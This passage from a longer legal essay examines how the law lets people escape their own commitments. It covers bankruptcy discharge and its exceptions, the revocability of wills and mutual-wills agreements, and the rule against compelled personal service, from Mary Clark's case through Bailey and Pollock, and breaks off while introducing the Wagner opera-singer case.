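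Many Chapter 13 plans fail. Hallinan cites evidence given to Congress in 1981 that debtors completed only 29.6 percent of them. In Chapter 7, the trustee rarely finds anything to sell. Hallinan also cites a 1983 government estimate that 97 percent of non-business cases left nothing for creditors. These figures are old, but they explain why Hallinan regards debtor relief as the main purpose of consumer bankruptcy in practice, even though the law began as a way to collect debts.

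The Administrative Office of the US Courts counted 533,337 non-business bankruptcy filings in the year to September 2025, up from 481,350 a year earlier. Recent changes to the rules have been modest. In June 2024 Congress let a temporary ceiling of $2.75 million on a Chapter 13 debtor's total debts expire, which brought back separate, lower limits for secured and unsecured debt. In April 2025 the dollar amounts in the Bankruptcy Code rose about 13 percent to reflect inflation. The federal exemption for a debtor's home, for example, rose from $27,900 to $31,575, though many states require residents to use the state's exemptions instead.

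Other countries make debtors wait longer. According to a 2012 comparison in *The Economist*, cited by Carlos and colleagues, a bankrupt could expect a discharge in under a year in the United States, just over a year in Britain, six years in Germany and nine in France. Germany has since cut its period to three years.

### One debtor's balance sheet

Suppose a hairdresser files under Chapter 7 after an illness. She has a car worth $9,000 on which she owes $6,000, $4,000 of furniture and clothes, $1,500 of tools, $2,500 in savings and a motorcycle worth $5,000. Her state exempts the furniture, clothes, tools and her $3,000 of equity in the car, but not the savings or the motorcycle.

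The trustee therefore collects $7,500. If the sale and administration cost $1,500, creditors share $6,000. The first $2,000 pays overdue child support. The remaining $4,000 goes to creditors with $50,000 of ordinary unsecured claims, who get eight cents on the dollar.

| Debt | Owed at filing | Paid by the trustee | Ended by the discharge | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child support arrears | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
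| Credit cards | $24,000 | $1,920 | $22,080 | $0 |
| Hospital bill | $11,000 | $880 | $10,120 | $0 |
| Student loan | $15,000 | $1,200 | $0 | $13,800 |
| Car loan | $6,000 | $0 | Her personal liability | $6,000, payable only from the car |

She loses the motorcycle and her savings, and $32,200 of her debt is discharged. The card company and the hospital can't collect from her future pay, but the student lender still can. The car lender can still repossess the car if she stops paying.

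In Chapter 13 she could keep the motorcycle and the savings. She would have to pay the unsecured creditors at least as much over the life of the plan, and she would get no discharge until the end.

### Debts that survive

The hairdresser still owes the student loan because § 523 of the Code excludes most student loans from discharge. It also excludes child support, many taxes, debts obtained by fraud, and compensation for deliberate and malicious injuries. Some spending just before bankruptcy is excluded too, because a person who buys luxuries on credit the week before filing probably never meant to pay. Student borrowers can still have their loans discharged if they prove that repayment would cause undue hardship.

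Debts for fraud and malicious injury are exempt from discharge because of how the debtor behaved, but child support is exempt because of how much the recipient needs the money. It survives even if the parent fell behind through no fault of their own.

Under § 727, the court can also deny the whole discharge if the debtor hid property to cheat creditors, destroyed financial records, lied under oath in the case, or received a Chapter 7 discharge in a case filed within the previous eight years. If the hairdresser had lied on one loan application, she might remain liable for that loan, but if she hides the motorcycle in her brother's garage and swears that she does not own one, she can lose the whole discharge. As in the bargain of 1706, the discharge depends on the debtor's honesty, but dishonesty is no longer punishable by death. Only individuals, not companies, can receive a Chapter 7 discharge.

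Bankruptcy does not always release an honest debtor from a debt. Kate and David Bartenwerfer renovated a house they owned together and sold it to a man named Buckley. According to Justia's *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), David ran the project and Kate was largely uninvolved. Both attested that they had disclosed all material facts. Buckley then found defects they had not mentioned and won a judgment of more than $200,000 against the couple, who filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy. David could not discharge the debt because it came from his own fraud. Kate argued that she could because she had not deceived anyone.

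All nine justices ruled against Kate Bartenwerfer in February 2023. According to SCOTUSblog's *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), they held that someone liable for a partner's fraud cannot discharge the debt, even if they were innocent. The Bankruptcy Code's exception to discharge covers money obtained by fraud and does not specify whose fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) responded to the complaint that this was unfair by saying that the Code balances the debtor's interests against others. California law had made Bartenwerfer liable, and bankruptcy law took that liability as given. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, added that the case involved partners and that the Court did not decide what would happen to a debtor who had no such relationship to the wrongdoer.

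The ruling is hard to reconcile with the idea that every honest but unfortunate debtor is entitled to a discharge. It makes more sense if the exception exists to protect fraud victims. Buckley lost the same amount whichever partner lied to him, and Kate had co-owned the house he overpaid for. But the ruling means a person can still owe a debt after bankruptcy because of someone else's dishonesty.

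### Giving up the right to a discharge

A borrower's promise in a loan agreement never to seek a discharge is void. Baird explains that a debtor can waive the discharge only after filing for bankruptcy, and only with the judge's approval. The judge must find that the debtor made an informed decision, and starts from a strong presumption that the debtor did not. In a 1997 Arkansas case, the judge refused a waiver after questioning the debtor and concluding that the debtor did not understand its effect. The wage assignment in *Local Loan* shows why the rule has to cover more than express waivers. Hunt never promised not to go bankrupt, but if his assignment had survived, it would have had much the same effect on his pay.

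A debtor may, however, promise again to pay a particular debt. This is called reaffirmation, and the debt is usually a car loan. The hairdresser's lender might threaten to take her car after the bankruptcy unless she agrees to become personally liable for the $6,000 again. She may think it reasonable to agree if she needs the car for work.

Reaffirming makes her personally liable if she defaults later. Suppose she reaffirms, pays for a few months and then defaults while she still owes $5,000. If the lender can sell the car for only $3,500, she owes the other $1,500. Without the reaffirmation, she would have lost the car and owed nothing. She also could not discharge the $1,500 in another Chapter 7 case for years.

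The Code therefore provides safeguards for reaffirmation. If the debtor has a lawyer, the lawyer must file a statement that the agreement is informed and voluntary, that it will not cause undue hardship, and that the lawyer has explained the consequences of default. A debtor without a lawyer must go before a judge, who explains these consequences in person. The debtor also has sixty days to cancel.

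Timing explains much of the difference between the two rules. A borrower who waives discharge in a loan agreement gives up protection against financial trouble that is hard to imagine and may never come. A bankrupt person who reaffirms a car loan already knows what insolvency is like and is deciding about one debt of a known size. The safeguards reduce the risk that financial pressure will distort that decision, but they don't remove it, because a person who needs the car to get to work is in a weak position to bargain.

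Baird finds the same approach in the rules on household goods. In a well-known 1965 case, *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.*, a customer still owed $164 on about $1,300 of furniture when she bought a stereo for $514. The contract made her earlier purchases security for the stereo as well. Local law would normally have protected her furniture from creditors, so in effect she had waived that protection in small print. Federal rules now prevent lenders from taking most such security unless the borrower hands the item over. Someone who wants to borrow against a wedding ring has to leave it with a pawnbroker, which few people do without thinking.

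Credit card purchases involve no equivalent ritual. Baird concludes that the law must ban advance waivers of discharge altogether for ordinary consumer credit, because it has no practical way to make people stop and think each time they pay with a card.

Student loans are harder to explain, since a student gives up most of the right to a discharge simply by borrowing. Baird defends this exception by arguing that people think carefully before leaving home or a job for full-time study, and that the education may raise the income that repays the loan. But the exception also covers many students whose courses require no such upheaval and may not raise their earnings. For them, Baird would want formalities closer to those for reaffirmation.

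Some debtors have tried to use bankruptcy to escape commitments that are not debts. In the 1980s the actress Tia Carrere was under contract to ABC to appear in the soap opera *General Hospital*. She wanted to join a prime-time show on another network and filed for bankruptcy to get out of the contract. The court refused to let her. Other courts have been more generous to performers, and Baird thinks the question is difficult. A promise not to work elsewhere gives the network a hold over the performer's future income, much like the assignment of wages in *Local Loan*. But the network may also have given the performer the training and exposure that made the new job possible.

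### Protection from poor judgement, or insurance

In *The Fresh-Start Policy in Bankruptcy Law* (1985), the bankruptcy scholar Thomas Jackson offered an influential explanation of why adults should be unable to give up a right that exists for their own benefit. He argued that people borrow too much because they have weak self-control and underestimate the chance that something will go wrong. Weak self-control leads them to choose spending now over security later, even when they would prefer otherwise on reflection.

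Baird illustrates the second problem using research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people underestimate the probability that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If a borrower faces five independent misfortunes, such as illness, divorce or job loss, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, but a borrower who considers each separately may dismiss all five.

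On this account, a person who borrows too much because they cannot imagine losing their job will waive the right to a discharge for the same reason.

On the rival view, discharge is a form of insurance. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 to 100 people and needs a 5 percent return to cover its costs. If everyone repays, each must pay $1,050. If four go bankrupt and pay nothing, the other 96 must each pay about $1,094. The extra $44 is in effect an insurance premium, and the four who go bankrupt make the claims.

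Like other insurance, discharge can encourage people to take the risks it covers. People who know they can escape a debt may borrow more, and those least likely to repay have the most reason to borrow. Defenders of the insurance view accept these drawbacks because discharge protects people against disasters that few could save for.

Baird argues that if insurance were the only reason for discharge, borrowers should be able to waive it. A careful borrower with a secure job could then waive discharge in return for a lower interest rate. The law forbids this, which Baird takes as a sign that its real concern is bad judgement.

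That inference is too quick, because insurance may also have to be compulsory. Suppose that 50 of the 100 borrowers know they are safe and waive the discharge in return for paying $1,050. The remaining 50 include all four who will go bankrupt, so the 46 who repay must pay about $1,141 each. The safest of them then have a reason to waive too, and if they do, the price rises again. Cover that everyone wanted at $44 may become unaffordable for the people who most need it. Hallinan, in a version of the theory that treats discharge as compulsory insurance, justifies the compulsion partly by consumers' limited competence and partly by the harm default does to the rest of society. Some of that harm falls on the bankrupt's children and on taxpayers, who did not agree to the waiver.

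Jackson's theory explains the ban on waivers well but does not fit the rules on who qualifies for a discharge. No bankruptcy judge asks whether the debtor was impulsive or overconfident. A cautious person who borrowed sensibly and then developed a rare disease gets the same discharge as someone who spent the money on holidays. The insurance theory explains the first case better, and Jackson's theory explains the second better. Neither theory requires the debtor to have become a different person since borrowing. The debtor may regret the loan, or may think it was a good decision that turned out badly.

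The two theories also differ on whether it is bad for borrowers if release makes lenders more cautious. On the insurance view, a refused loan harms the borrower, who loses the chance to spread spending over good years and bad. On Jackson's view, it may help someone who has trouble resisting credit, though it still harms a borrower with good self-control, and a lender cannot easily tell the two apart.

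### Evidence on debtors and on the price of credit

People who obtain debt relief differ in many ways from those who do not, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. In *Debt Relief and Debtor Outcomes*, Dobbie and Song (2015) avoided this problem by using courts' random assignment of bankruptcy cases to judges. Some judges dismiss more Chapter 13 cases than others, so two similar debtors can get different results because they were assigned different judges.

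A study that matched 500,000 bankruptcy filings to tax and foreclosure records estimated that Chapter 13 protection raised a debtor's annual earnings by $5,562. Over five years, protection also reduced the chance of dying by an estimated 1.2 percentage points and the chance of losing a home to foreclosure by 19.1 points. Most of the difference arose because life got worse for people whose cases the courts dismissed. Those who received protection gained little compared with their earlier position.

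These are large effects, and the result for earnings fits Sutherland's argument that a worker needs to be able to keep future wages. But the method measures the effect only on debtors whose outcome depended on which judge they were assigned. The results also concern Chapter 13, in which debtors keep their homes and make payments for years. Chapter 7, which releases debtors sooner, might have different effects.

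In *The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform*, Gross, Kluender, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied how bankruptcy law affects the interest rates borrowers pay. In 2005 Congress made bankruptcy more expensive and more difficult, partly through the means test. The change reduced the risk of bankruptcy more for people with some credit scores than for others. Interest rates fell most for the groups whose risk fell most, as would be expected if lenders passed on their savings. Each one-point fall in the percentage of people filing lowered credit card rates by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points.

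Like the lenders in Hillel's time, modern lenders respond by refusing to lend, but they also charge more. The estimate implies that a person who carries a $5,000 card balance all year saves $35 to $45 for each percentage point fall in the risk of bankruptcy. The same study found that an uninsured hospital stay was 70 percent less likely to end in bankruptcy relief after the reform. Many people with hospital bills they could not pay therefore went without a discharge, while credit became slightly cheaper for cardholders who never came near bankruptcy.

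## Wills that can always be changed

A testator, meaning a person who has made a will, can cut out anyone named in it at any time, with or without a reason. Unlike a lender seeking repayment, these people have usually given nothing in return.

The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a set of proposals from the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, identifies three characteristics of a will. It records the testator's wishes for their property, it operates only at death, and the testator can revoke it. The second characteristic largely explains the third. If a woman leaves her house to her nephew in her will, she still owns it while she is alive and can sell it, mortgage it or let it fall into disrepair. The nephew cannot object to any of this, so it would be odd if he could object to her changing the will.

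### Declaring a will irrevocable

She might try to reassure the nephew by writing in the will that she will never revoke it. English judges considered that possibility in 1609, in a case about arbitration. According to the law report in Trans-Lex's *Vynior's Case*, Robert Vynior and William Wilde had quarrelled over 22 pence of parish tax in a Norfolk village. They agreed to let an arbitrator decide, and Wilde signed a bond promising to pay Vynior £20 if he did not stand by the outcome. A few weeks later, Wilde withdrew the arbitrator's authority before any decision had been made.

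The judges held that Wilde could revoke the arbitrator's authority despite his promise. They reasoned that such authority was by its nature revocable, and that "my act or my words cannot alter the judgment of the law". They said that someone who declares a will irrevocable may likewise still revoke it. But Wilde had to pay the £20, more than two hundred times the sum in dispute, because a person could agree in advance to pay for revoking, even though nobody could give up the power to revoke.

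The judges' reasoning is nearly circular, since it amounts to saying that wills are revocable because they are wills. A better justification is that a testator who declares a will irrevocable gives up the power to respond to decades of births, quarrels and changes of fortune, usually for nothing in return. A borrower who waived the right to a bankruptcy discharge, by contrast, might get a cheaper loan.

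### Revoking a will, and the capacity to do it

Under the Wills Act 1837, which still governs wills in England and Wales, a person can revoke a will by making a new one, by signing a declaration before two witnesses, or by destroying it with the intention of revoking it. Destruction and intention are both required. In *Cheese v. Lovejoy* (1877), a man crossed out parts of his will, wrote on the back that he had revoked it and threw it among some waste paper. A servant rescued it, and after his death the court upheld the will because he had never destroyed it.

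The Law Commission wants to make such results rarer. Its draft Bill would let a court give effect to any record of the testator's wishes, including a video or sound recording, if those wishes were clear, genuine and unchanged at death.

English courts require the same mental capacity for tearing up a will as for making one. Under the test from *Banks v. Goodfellow* (1870), testators must be able to understand what a will does, roughly what they own, and who has a claim on them, such as their children. No mental disorder may distort their affections or influence their choices.

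People do not have to give a good reason for changing their wills. Sloan (2025), in *Borkowski's Law of Succession*, describes *Hughes v. Pritchard* (2022), in which a man with moderately severe dementia changed his will after one of his sons died. His doctor found that he had capacity but wrongly believed the changes were minor. The trial judge struck down the new will, partly because the man could not appreciate how much he was changing. The Court of Appeal restored it, holding that the judge had wrongly considered fairness and expected the man to justify the change.

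Once a testator loses capacity, the last valid will stands, even if the testator's feelings have since changed. Only the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who lack capacity, can then change it, by making a will on the testator's behalf.

It can be unclear whether a change of feeling comes from the person or the illness. Suppose dementia makes a retired teacher indifferent to her daughter and devoted to a neighbour, but she can still explain what she owns and what her daughter would lose. Under *Banks*, a new will in the neighbour's favour would probably fail, because a disorder has altered her affections. The Law Commission proposes replacing *Banks* with the test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, under which a person must be able to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. It accepts that some people whose illness has changed their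 feelings and values might then be able to make a will.

The Commission mainly argues that having two tests is confusing, since the Court of Protection already applies the 2005 Act to living people. Sloan reports that the legal scholars Bedford and Brook object because they think the *Banks* test is better for judging whether a decision is authentic. They have identified a real drawback, because if people can revoke wills so that their final wishes prevail, courts need some way to decide which wishes are theirs, and the 2005 Act largely doesn't address this.

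### Marriage

In England and Wales, a marriage or civil partnership revokes any earlier will, whether or not the couple know it. The exception is a will made in contemplation of that particular marriage. Hunters Law's *Marriage and the Revocation of Wills* (2026) explains that the rule was originally meant to ensure that a surviving spouse received something.

Suppose a widow with £500,000 has left everything to her two children. She remarries and dies without making another will, so the rules of intestacy decide who inherits. Her husband receives a fixed sum, which Sloan gives as £322,000 for deaths since July 2023, and half of the remaining £178,000. He gets £411,000 and her personal belongings, while her children share £89,000, though she may have died believing that they would get everything.

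The Law Commission found that most people have never heard of the rule that marriage revokes a will. It also worries about predatory marriage, which is marrying a vulnerable, often elderly, person for their money. Marrying requires less mental capacity than making a will, so a person can revoke a will by marrying and then be unable to make a new one. Even a marriage without capacity revokes a will because, as Geldards' *The Wills Bill 2025* points out, such a marriage is voidable rather than void.

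The Commission recommended abolishing the rule. It argued that many couples now live together for years before marrying, and that people who remarry later in life often still want their property to go to their own children. A spouse left out of the will could still ask a court for reasonable provision under the Inheritance (Provision for Family and Dependants) Act 1975.

Boodle Hatfield's *Modernising Wills* (2025), a law firm's commentary, objects that a widowed spouse should not have to go to court, and that abolition would not deal with predatory marriage. The second objection is partly right, because a predatory spouse would still inherit from someone who had no will, and might persuade a victim who still had capacity to sign a new will. On the first, someone may have to go to court under either rule. At present the children of the first marriage may have to, and their position is weaker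 than a spouse's because a child can claim only what is needed for maintenance, while a spouse's claim has no such limit.

The government has not yet decided whether to accept the recommendation. *Modernising Wills* (Westminster Brief, 2026) reproduces a parliamentary exchange from June 2026 in which the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, called it "well evidenced" but did not commit to it. That autumn a House of Lords committee complained about the lack of progress. *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (Rose, 2026) reports Sackman's reply that work was "actively progressing" and that a formal response would come as soon as possible. Sackman was most positive about electronic wills. As of late November 2026, marriage still revoked a will.

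### Divorce

Divorce has a narrower effect. In England it cancels gifts to the former spouse, as if that person had died on the day of the divorce, and leaves the rest of the will in force. Many American states have similar laws. Section 2-804 of the Uniform Probate Code, a model statute that states can adopt, also cancels gifts to the former spouse's relatives and covers property that passes outside a will, such as life insurance proceeds.

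The US Supreme Court considered a law of this kind in *Sveen v. Melin* (2018). Mark Sveen had named his wife, Kaye Melin, as the beneficiary of his life insurance in 1998, with his two children next in line. In 2002 Minnesota extended its divorce rule to life insurance. The couple divorced in 2007, and Sveen died in 2011 without having changed the policy. Melin argued that the state had unconstitutionally interfered with a contract Sveen had made before the law existed.

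The Court ruled 8–1 for the children. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that most people do not want their insurance money to go to a former spouse, and that Sveen could have reversed the effect by sending the insurer a form. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, arguing that choosing who gets the money is the whole point of life insurance, and that some people do want to provide for a former spouse.

Both the marriage rule and the divorce rule assume that the testator has changed their mind. This is probably true for most couples who divorce, but the assumption is less reliable for marriage now that so many people already have children and property when they marry. A testator can correct the effect of either rule with a new document, but only if they know that the law has changed their arrangements.

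### Mutual wills

Suppose Ruth and Martin are married, and each has a child from an earlier relationship. Each owns £300,000. They want the survivor to have everything and the two children to share whatever is left, so they make matching wills and agree not to change them. Lawyers call these mutual wills.

While Martin and Ruth are both alive, either can withdraw by telling the other, who can then make new plans too. Martin dies without changing his will, and Ruth inherits his £300,000. She later marries Paul, makes a new will leaving everything to him, and dies with £500,000.

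If Ruth and Martin had made no agreement, Paul would receive the whole £500,000 and Martin's son would get nothing. Because they did agree, a court will hold that Ruth's property is subject to a trust, which means that one person holds it for the benefit of others. If the agreement covered everything the survivor owned, Ruth's daughter and Martin's son will receive £250,000 each.

Ruth's new will is nevertheless valid. Sloan quotes the judge in *Naidoo v. Barton* (2023), who said that a mutual wills agreement is "a contract first" and lies outside the wills. Ruth remained free to revoke her will, and her marriage to Paul would have revoked it anyway, but neither revocation nor marriage could release the property from the trust. Martin had kept his side of the agreement by leaving her his money, and he could no longer respond if she broke it.

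Ruth could spend the money on ordinary living but could not give Paul the house to defeat the agreement. It is not always clear which gifts would defeat it, which makes the agreement hard to comply with. Courts also want clear evidence that a couple meant to bind themselves, since many couples make matching wills without giving up the right to change them. Paul may need support too, and the Law Commission recommends that courts be able to draw on property under a mutual wills agreement when a spouse or dependant claims provision under the 1975 Act.

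The couple in *Naidoo* had made mutual wills that left the survivor's estate to one son, Barton. He ran their business, held a power of attorney over their affairs and had suggested making the wills mutual. After Dr Naidoo died, Mrs Naidoo made a new will that left Barton out. The judge observed that mutual wills are rarely wise because "much may change during the life of the survivor". But he set the agreement aside because Barton had not rebutted the presumption that he had used undue influence over his parents, not because Mrs Naidoo's wishes had changed.

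Courts presume undue influence in lifetime transactions where one person trusted another and the deal needs explaining. Anyone who challenges a will for undue influence must currently prove it. The difference makes some sense, because a testator who escapes a bully can write a new will, while someone who has made a binding agreement needs a court's help to get out of it.

### Other contracts not to revoke

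People can make similar promises outside marriage. A man might agree in writing to leave his housekeeper £50,000 if she works for him at reduced wages until he dies, and promise not to revoke the gift. If he revokes it in a new will, that will is valid, but the housekeeper can claim the £50,000 from his estate as a creditor. Like Wilde, he can revoke the gift but has to pay for doing so, although in this case his heirs bear the cost.

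Where marriage automatically revokes a will, even these contracts are less secure. In *In re Marsland* (1939), a husband had promised in a separation agreement not to revoke his will. He later divorced and remarried, and the new marriage revoked the will. The English Court of Appeal held that he had not broken his promise, because it covered only deliberate revocation. A beneficiary who wants protection against remarriage therefore needs the testator to promise to leave them the property, as well as not to revoke the will.

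### Giving property away during life

A person who wants to make a gift they cannot revoke can give the property away immediately. Suppose a grandmother wants her grandson to have £100,000. If she leaves it to him in her will, she can still change her mind or spend the money on a care home. If she transfers it to a trustee to hold for him under an irrevocable trust, she can no longer take it back or spend it on her own care.

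A trust document can make the trust irrevocable, although the same declaration has no effect in a will. In England, the creator of a trust cannot revoke it unless the document reserves that power. Most American states now presume the opposite, so the creator has to state that the trust is irrevocable. The creator of an irrevocable trust cannot take the money back because of regret alone, though a court can undo a trust that someone created under undue influence or through a serious mistake.

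The grandson has paid nothing in either case, so a beneficiary's failure to pay cannot fully explain why wills are revocable. It also matters that the testator still owns the property. Revoking a will takes away the grandson's hope of inheriting, but revoking the trust would take away property that already belongs to him. The trust also makes the grandmother give up the property at once. A will takes nothing from her while she is alive, so she has less reason to think hard about whether she wants the will to be permanent.

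### People who relied on a promise

Some beneficiaries have given up a great deal because they expected to inherit. In *Taylor v. Dickens* (1998), a gardener stopped charging an elderly woman for his work after she said she would leave him her house. She made a will in his favour but later changed it. The judge rejected his claim because the gardener knew that people can change their wills, and the woman had never promised not to change hers.

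The Court of Appeal disapproved of that reasoning two years later in *Gillett v. Holt*. Geoffrey Gillett had left school to work for a farmer, Ken Holt, and stayed for almost forty years while Holt repeatedly assured him that he would inherit. The court accepted that wills are revocable but held that Holt's assurances were more than a statement of his current plans. They became binding because Gillett had relied on them and organised his life around them.

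Lawyers call this doctrine proprietary estoppel. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Guest and another (Appellant) v Guest (Respondent)* (2022), a claimant must show that someone promised them an interest in property and that they reasonably relied on the promise to their detriment. They do not need a contract, which matters because English law generally requires contracts for land to be in writing, and few farming families draw one up.

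Andrew Guest, the eldest child of David and Josephine Guest, lived and worked on his parents' farm, Tump Farm, for some thirty years at very low wages. According to Construction Law Reporter's *Guest and another v Guest* (2022), they had promised him a substantial part of the farm, but the relationship broke down and they cut him out of their wills. He sued while they were both alive. The trial judge ordered them to pay him about £1.3 million immediately, which would have forced them to sell the farm.

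The Supreme Court agreed that Andrew had a claim but split three to two on how to measure it. According to Exchange Chambers' *Proprietary estoppel following Guest v Guest [2022] UKSC 27*, the majority started from what Andrew had expected to receive, while the minority would mainly have compensated him for what he had lost by relying on the promise.

The difference can be large. Suppose a son works on a farm for thirty years at £10,000 a year below the market wage, expecting to inherit land worth £2 million. His lost wages come to £300,000 before interest, less than a sixth of what he was promised. The minority's approach avoids giving him a windfall, but lost wages leave out much of what he gave up, such as the chance to train for another career or buy his own land, and no court can reliably value those losses after thirty years.

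Lord Briggs, for the majority, wrote that the simplest remedy is normally "to hold the promisor to his promise". A court can award less if enforcing the promise would be out of all proportion to what the claimant gave up. It should also avoid giving the claimant more than was promised, and Andrew had been promised an inheritance, not money during his parents' lifetime.

The Court therefore gave the parents a choice. They could put the farm into a trust for their children and keep the use of it for life, or they could pay Andrew at once, with a deduction for receiving the money early. If a promised share is worth £1 million and the parents are likely to live another twenty years, a discount of 3 percent a year reduces the payment to about £554,000. The Court left the actual figures for the family to agree or for a lower court to settle.

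Andrew's claim depended on his parents' promise as well as his work. A daughter who gives up her job to nurse her father for ten years, hoping for the house but never hearing him promise it, cannot use the same doctrine, even if she gives up as much as Andrew did. Her father is free to change his will until he dies. If he leaves the house to a charity, she can ask for reasonable provision under the 1975 Act, but as an adult child she can claim only for her maintenance.

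## Contracts to work for someone

Suppose a father hires his daughter to nurse him on a ten-year salaried contract, and she leaves after one year. He can claim damages, but no American court will order her to go back. Dagan and Heller point out that until the nineteenth century, the law enforced employment contracts with both court orders and criminal penalties. One of the first American judgments to reject that approach concerned a woman who had been a slave.

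### Mary Clark's indenture

According to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *Mary Clark*, an annotated history of her case, Benjamin Harrison bought Clark in Kentucky in 1814, when she was about 13. He took her to Vincennes, in the Indiana Territory, and had her sign an indenture, a contract to serve him for thirty years. In 1816 Indiana adopted a constitution that prohibited involuntary servitude. Four months later Harrison cancelled the indenture, his uncle G. W. Johnston paid him $350, and Clark signed a new one, binding her to work as Johnston's house maid for twenty years. Territorial law would have allowed Harrison to sell the old indenture instead. The Bureau suggests that the two men may have wanted Clark to appear to have bound herself freely.

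In 1821 Clark asked the county court to release her, but it sent her back to Johnston because she had signed the contract voluntarily. That November, in *Case of Clark*, the Indiana Supreme Court freed her. Judge Holman accepted that she had signed of her own free will, and he declined to let her being Black affect how he treated the contract. He therefore had to decide whether someone who had agreed to serve could still be serving involuntarily.

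Holman held that the law presumed Clark's service to be voluntary while she worked without complaint. By going to court, she showed that she was "willing to serve no longer", and no presumption could override that. Holman thus relied on what Clark wanted five years after signing, whereas ordinary contract law relies on what the parties agreed to when they signed.

Holman also gave practical reasons for not ordering a servant to work. Someone who loses a lawsuit feels humiliated at having to do what they refused to do, and a servant would have to do it, perhaps for years, under the supervision of the person who won the case against her. Johnston replied, in effect, that he was not asking for an order and only wanted the court to leave him alone. Holman thought that was worse, because if the law would not force Clark to work, it could not let Johnston force her.

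The judgment did not help apprentices. Holman said they could still be made to serve because they were minors, whom the law regarded as having no will of their own. Being underage was therefore a reason to keep apprentices at work, although it also let young people undo purchases.

Holman did not declare Clark's contract void either. He contrasted it with indentures that Black people had signed outside Indiana. The state constitution made those void, so a master could not even claim damages under them. Johnston could presumably still have sued Clark for his losses, though she probably had little to pay him with.

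The historian Robert Steinfeld, whom the Bureau quotes, credits the case with the first full statement of the idea that work becomes involuntary once a worker wants to leave and cannot. Several other indentured servants in the county sued successfully in the following months. But Lighty's *Mary Clark Research Summary* notes that censuses still recorded slaves in Indiana through 1840.

### Prison for quitting

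The Thirteenth Amendment banned involuntary servitude throughout the United States in 1865, except as punishment for a crime. Two years later Congress outlawed peonage, the practice of forcing people to work off a debt. Several states then found a way to use criminal law against workers who left.

In December 1907 Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker in Alabama, agreed to work for the Riverside Company for a year at $12 a month. The company advanced him $15, which it would recover by deducting $1.25 a month from his wages. Bailey worked through January and a few days of February, then left without repaying the advance. A court fined him $30 and sentenced him to 136 days of hard labour if he did not pay the fine and costs.

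Formally, Alabama punished workers for taking an advance with the intention of cheating the employer, not for quitting. But under a 1903 amendment, a jury could infer that intention solely from the worker's leaving without good cause and keeping the money. Alabama's courts also barred defendants from testifying about their own unspoken intentions, so Bailey had almost no way to answer the charge.

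The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the presumption in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911). Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that Alabama could not let the company seize Bailey and hold him until he had worked off the $15, so it could not achieve the same thing by threatening him with jail. Bailey's agreement to do the work made no difference, because otherwise any employer could get round the Thirteenth Amendment by lending workers money on their first day. Bailey owed compensation for breaking his contract, but the state could not make him work.

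Oliver Wendell Holmes, by then a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He argued that fines encourage people to keep their promises just as damages do, only more strongly. In his view, the state should prohibit improper contracts but may support proper ones. He also warned that employers would offer worse terms if they had no remedy when workers left.

Holmes was right that the difference between criminal penalties and damages is partly one of degree, since a large enough damages claim can also keep someone in a job. But a worker who owns nothing has much more to fear from jail than from a damages award, so criminal penalties gave employers the most power over the people least able to bargain.

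Alabama let an employer pay a convict's fine and have the convict work off the debt. A convict who stopped working committed a new offence, which brought a new fine. The Supreme Court held this arrangement unconstitutional in 1914.

Florida's legislature repealed a law like Alabama's after *Bailey*, but restored the presumption of fraud in 1919 and enacted it twice more in the 1940s. In October 1942 an illiterate Black labourer named Pollock took a $5 advance and did not work it off. He had no lawyer and believed that leaving an employer while owing money was itself the crime, so he pleaded guilty. The county judge fined him $100, with sixty days in jail if he could not pay. To appeal, he had to post a $500 bond.

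In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), Florida argued that the presumption was irrelevant because Pollock had pleaded guilty. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. Justice Robert Jackson thought the threat of conviction had helped to produce the plea. He also looked at Maine, where a 1907 law for the lumber industry contained no such presumption. Recruiters in Boston told labourers that the camps were near a town, and some then had to walk 60 or 70 miles into the forest. Local justices convicted those who left before working off their advances, often without asking whether they had meant to cheat anyone.

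Jackson's main argument was economic. A worker's defence against bad pay and bad treatment is "the right to change employers", and an employer whose workers cannot leave has no reason to treat them better. Conditions then get worse for everyone who competes with those workers for jobs. This reason for release applies whether or not the worker has changed or regrets the contract. It also explains why the worker's consent is not enough, since the contract also harms other workers, who did not consent to it.

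States can still punish real fraud. Jackson gave the example of someone who collects advances from several employers for the same months of work.

### Damages, but no order to work

Under the modern rule, a promise of personal service "will not be specifically enforced" (Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 367, reproduced by Open Casebook). Most American employees never need this rule because they work at will, so they can leave at any time without breaking a contract. It matters to people who have promised to stay for a fixed period, as many teachers, coaches and performers do.

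A teacher who leaves halfway through a ten-month contract owes the school the extra cost of replacing her. If a court ordered her to teach, she could be jailed for contempt if she refused, which would bring back much of the pressure that the Supreme Court condemned in *Bailey*. *Specific Performance: Contracts of Personal Service*, a textbook chapter, lists the resemblance to servitude among the traditional reasons for the rule against such orders. Judges also find it hard to supervise work and are reluctant to make people work together again after they have lost trust in each other. They also did not want to give one side a remedy that the other could not have.

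Dagan and Heller reject that last reason. Work is often central to an employee's life, but a corporation with thousands of staff has no comparable stake in any one of them. Dagan and Heller would therefore let employees bargain for a right to reinstatement, but would not order anyone to work. A small family firm might deserve the same protection as an employee. American courts almost never reinstate someone under ordinary contract law. They often do so under employment statutes, and arbitrators often do so under union agreements.

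### Stopping a singer from singing elsewhere

Damages are a poor substitute for a star performer. Johanna Wagner, a German opera singer, agreed to sing for Benjamin Lumley at Her Majesty's Theatre in London for three months in 1852, and not to sing anywhere else without his written permission. She then accepted a higher offer from Covent Garden. Lumley could hardly prove how many tickets he would have sold if she had kept her promise.

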